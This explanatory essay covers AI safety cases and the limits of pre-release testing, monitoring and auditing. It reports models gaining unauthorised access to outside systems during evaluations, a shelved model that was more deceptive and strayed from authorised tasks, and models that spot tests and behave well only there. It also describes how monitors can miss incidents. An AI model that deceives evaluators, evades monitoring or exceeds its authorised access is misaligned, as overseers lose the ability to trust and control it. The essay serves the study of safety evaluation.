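A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It can include test results, but also evidence about how developers trained the system and what would limit the damage if it failed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains an argument of this kind about misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It has eight main claims, in summary:

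1. Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from unnoticed misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low.
5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment in claims 2 and 4.
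6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from the kind in claim 3.
7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which harm could happen.
8. The risk that someone deliberately makes a model misaligned is low.

The list states much of what Barnett and Thiergart asked developers to declare. Claim 7, for instance, is close to their first assumption. The report also names ways the argument could fail, such as models having stronger hidden capabilities or recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes.

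Claim 3 rests on four arguments, which draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, how Anthropic trained the models in question, and tests of those models. Two of the arguments lead to the conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely", but the overall claim is that it is "very unlikely". Combining the arguments to reach a stronger conclusion is reasonable if they have different weaknesses.

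Suppose four checks each miss 30% of dangerous models and always pass safe ones. If their errors are independent, all four will miss a dangerous model only 0.8% of the time, so four passes reduce the odds of danger by a factor of about 120. But suppose 20% of dangerous models detect every check and behave well during it. Each check can still have a 30% miss rate, but all four will miss about 20% of dangerous models. Four passes then reduce the odds by only a factor of about 5, and a hundred more checks of the same kind would hardly reduce them further.

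Kaur makes the same point using information theory. If a model adopts one strategy whenever it infers that it is in a test, evaluators see that strategy in every test, and the tests together cannot reveal more about the model than the strategy does. Kaur suggests giving each piece of evidence a maximum weight, so that nobody could claim more confidence than the total allows, but doubts that this would work in real safety cases, which mix numbers with qualitative arguments.

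The argument therefore depends heavily on the chance that an assessment would have caught a dangerous model. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, notes that Anthropic argued in its April report on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, that its assessment would probably have detected coherent misalignment. Safeguards provide a different kind of support, because claims 5 and 6 could hold even if every test had missed the problem, provided the model could not get round the safeguards too.

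### Asking less of the tests

Limiting how a system is used can lower the reliability it needs. Suppose customers ask the pharmacy chatbot 100,000 dose questions a year, and the chain wants to expect no more than one excessive dose a year to reach a customer. If pharmacists check each answer first and catch 95% of excessive doses, the chatbot can produce 20 a year instead of one and still meet the target. The chain could also start with a tenth of its branches, so that the chatbot answers fewer questions.

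| Arrangement | Dose questions a year | Highest acceptable failure rate | Independent clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All branches, no check | 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| All branches, pharmacist checks | 100,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 |
| One branch in ten, pharmacist checks | 10,000 | 1 in 500 | 1,500 |

The chain's evaluation gave an upper bound of 1 in 700, so it supports only the last arrangement. The first year in those branches would add 10,000 checked answers to questions from actual customers, more than three times as many as the evaluation had. If few or none of those answers are failures, the chain can consider extending the service.

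These benefits depend on the pharmacists checking every answer carefully. Someone who has approved a thousand correct answers may not read the next one closely. If pharmacists catch only half of the excessive doses, the chatbot can produce no more than two a year in the trial branches, and the acceptable failure rate becomes 1 in 5,000, which the evaluation does not support. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Klain, 2026), written by a professional software tester, goes further and denies that a person clicking "approve" is a meaningful control at all. The chain could measure how many wrong answers the pharmacists catch by planting some among the chatbot's real answers.

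AI developers limit access in a similar way. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, as Anthropic explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organisations that do defensive or medical research can apply for Mythos, which has fewer restrictions. Fewer people can therefore try to misuse Mythos, and Anthropic knows who has access to it.

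Safeguards can also block harmless requests. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic temporarily set a wider safety margin against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions) while it worked on making its filters block fewer of these requests.

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can also withdraw it or tighten its restrictions when a new problem appears, as OpenAI did when it paused internal access to its long-running model. A developer that has published the weights cannot recall every copy, so the argument for release must depend much more on tests done beforehand.

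### Looking for failures after the tests

Monitoring and incident reports can reveal failures that tests missed, but monitoring can miss them too. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, although their instructions described a simulation without internet access.

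Anthropic had found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what the models did). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts from models that also had internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while preparing material for an outside review by METR, and found a fourth incident from January.

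Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious.

Finding all four known incidents is some evidence that the search works, but a search that detected only 47% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of finding all four. The known incidents may also have been easier to find than unknown ones, since the searchers knew what they looked like. Claude reviewed transcripts from other Claude models, and it could miss the same problems they do.

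### Release decisions in 2026

In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents. The estimate covers models the company uses internally as well as those it sells. One internal model, "Model 2", appeared to be more powerful than Anthropic's best public model, and the company had no plan to release it, according to Axios in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

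The rating was still "low" for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. It is an overall judgement with no stated probability, so readers cannot tell how far the rating would have to rise before Anthropic held a model back. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with the rating, but describes such assessments as "ultimately" a matter of "vibes", since Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel. He adds that this usually leads to good decisions.

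Incomplete tests can be enough to stop a release, because failures in a limited set of tests can show that a model is unacceptable. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October 2026, after the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

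A pass that follows a failure needs more careful interpretation. Suppose each unsafe version of a model has a 20% chance of passing a set of tests, and the results are independent. A developer who tries five unsafe versions then has a 67% chance that at least one will pass. Tests that nobody used during retraining give better evidence, which is one reason Kaur wants independent bodies to keep some test sets private.

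Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects testing to get harder as models improve. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues for slowing the development of new capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In a passage that Klain quotes, he warns that more intelligent models are better at deceiving tests and may therefore "appear aligned while having serious problems". He wants a much broader set of evaluations, with interpretability research to cross-check them, and thinks a lot of progress is possible in one to two years.

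Klain replies that Amodei mistakes a basic problem for a shortage of tests. If a model can deceive evaluations, testers cannot know whether they are seeing the behaviour that matters, and adding tests built on the same assumptions will not help them find out. Klain also objects to saying that models "deceive" tests, because it distracts from the responsibility of the people who release the models.

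The calculation with four checks supports Klain's objection to adding more tests of the same kind. But Amodei also proposes looking inside the model, which could reveal something its answers don't show. It is uncertain whether interpretability will be reliable enough in one to two years, and Klain gives little specific argument against that part of the proposal.

### Outside auditors and the law

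Independent evaluators can challenge a developer's judgement, but their value depends on what they can see and publish. METR based its summary of Mythos 5.2 on ordinary access to the model and some information from Anthropic. It worked without payment and wrote the first draft, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. The same month, METR published a broader assessment of AI research at Anthropic, for which it had much more internal information.

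Barnett and Thiergart recommend giving auditors the same access as the developer's own staff, including versions of the model without safety training. As a similar first step, Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company with "employee-like access", check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators and proposes a law covering them, testing and auditing.

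The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, calls for similar steps across the industry. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start before those standards exist.

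The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing. They must also reduce the risks they identify, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, the Act requires tests against measures and probability thresholds that the developer has chosen in advance to suit the system's purpose. It does not specify a failure rate or a number of tests.
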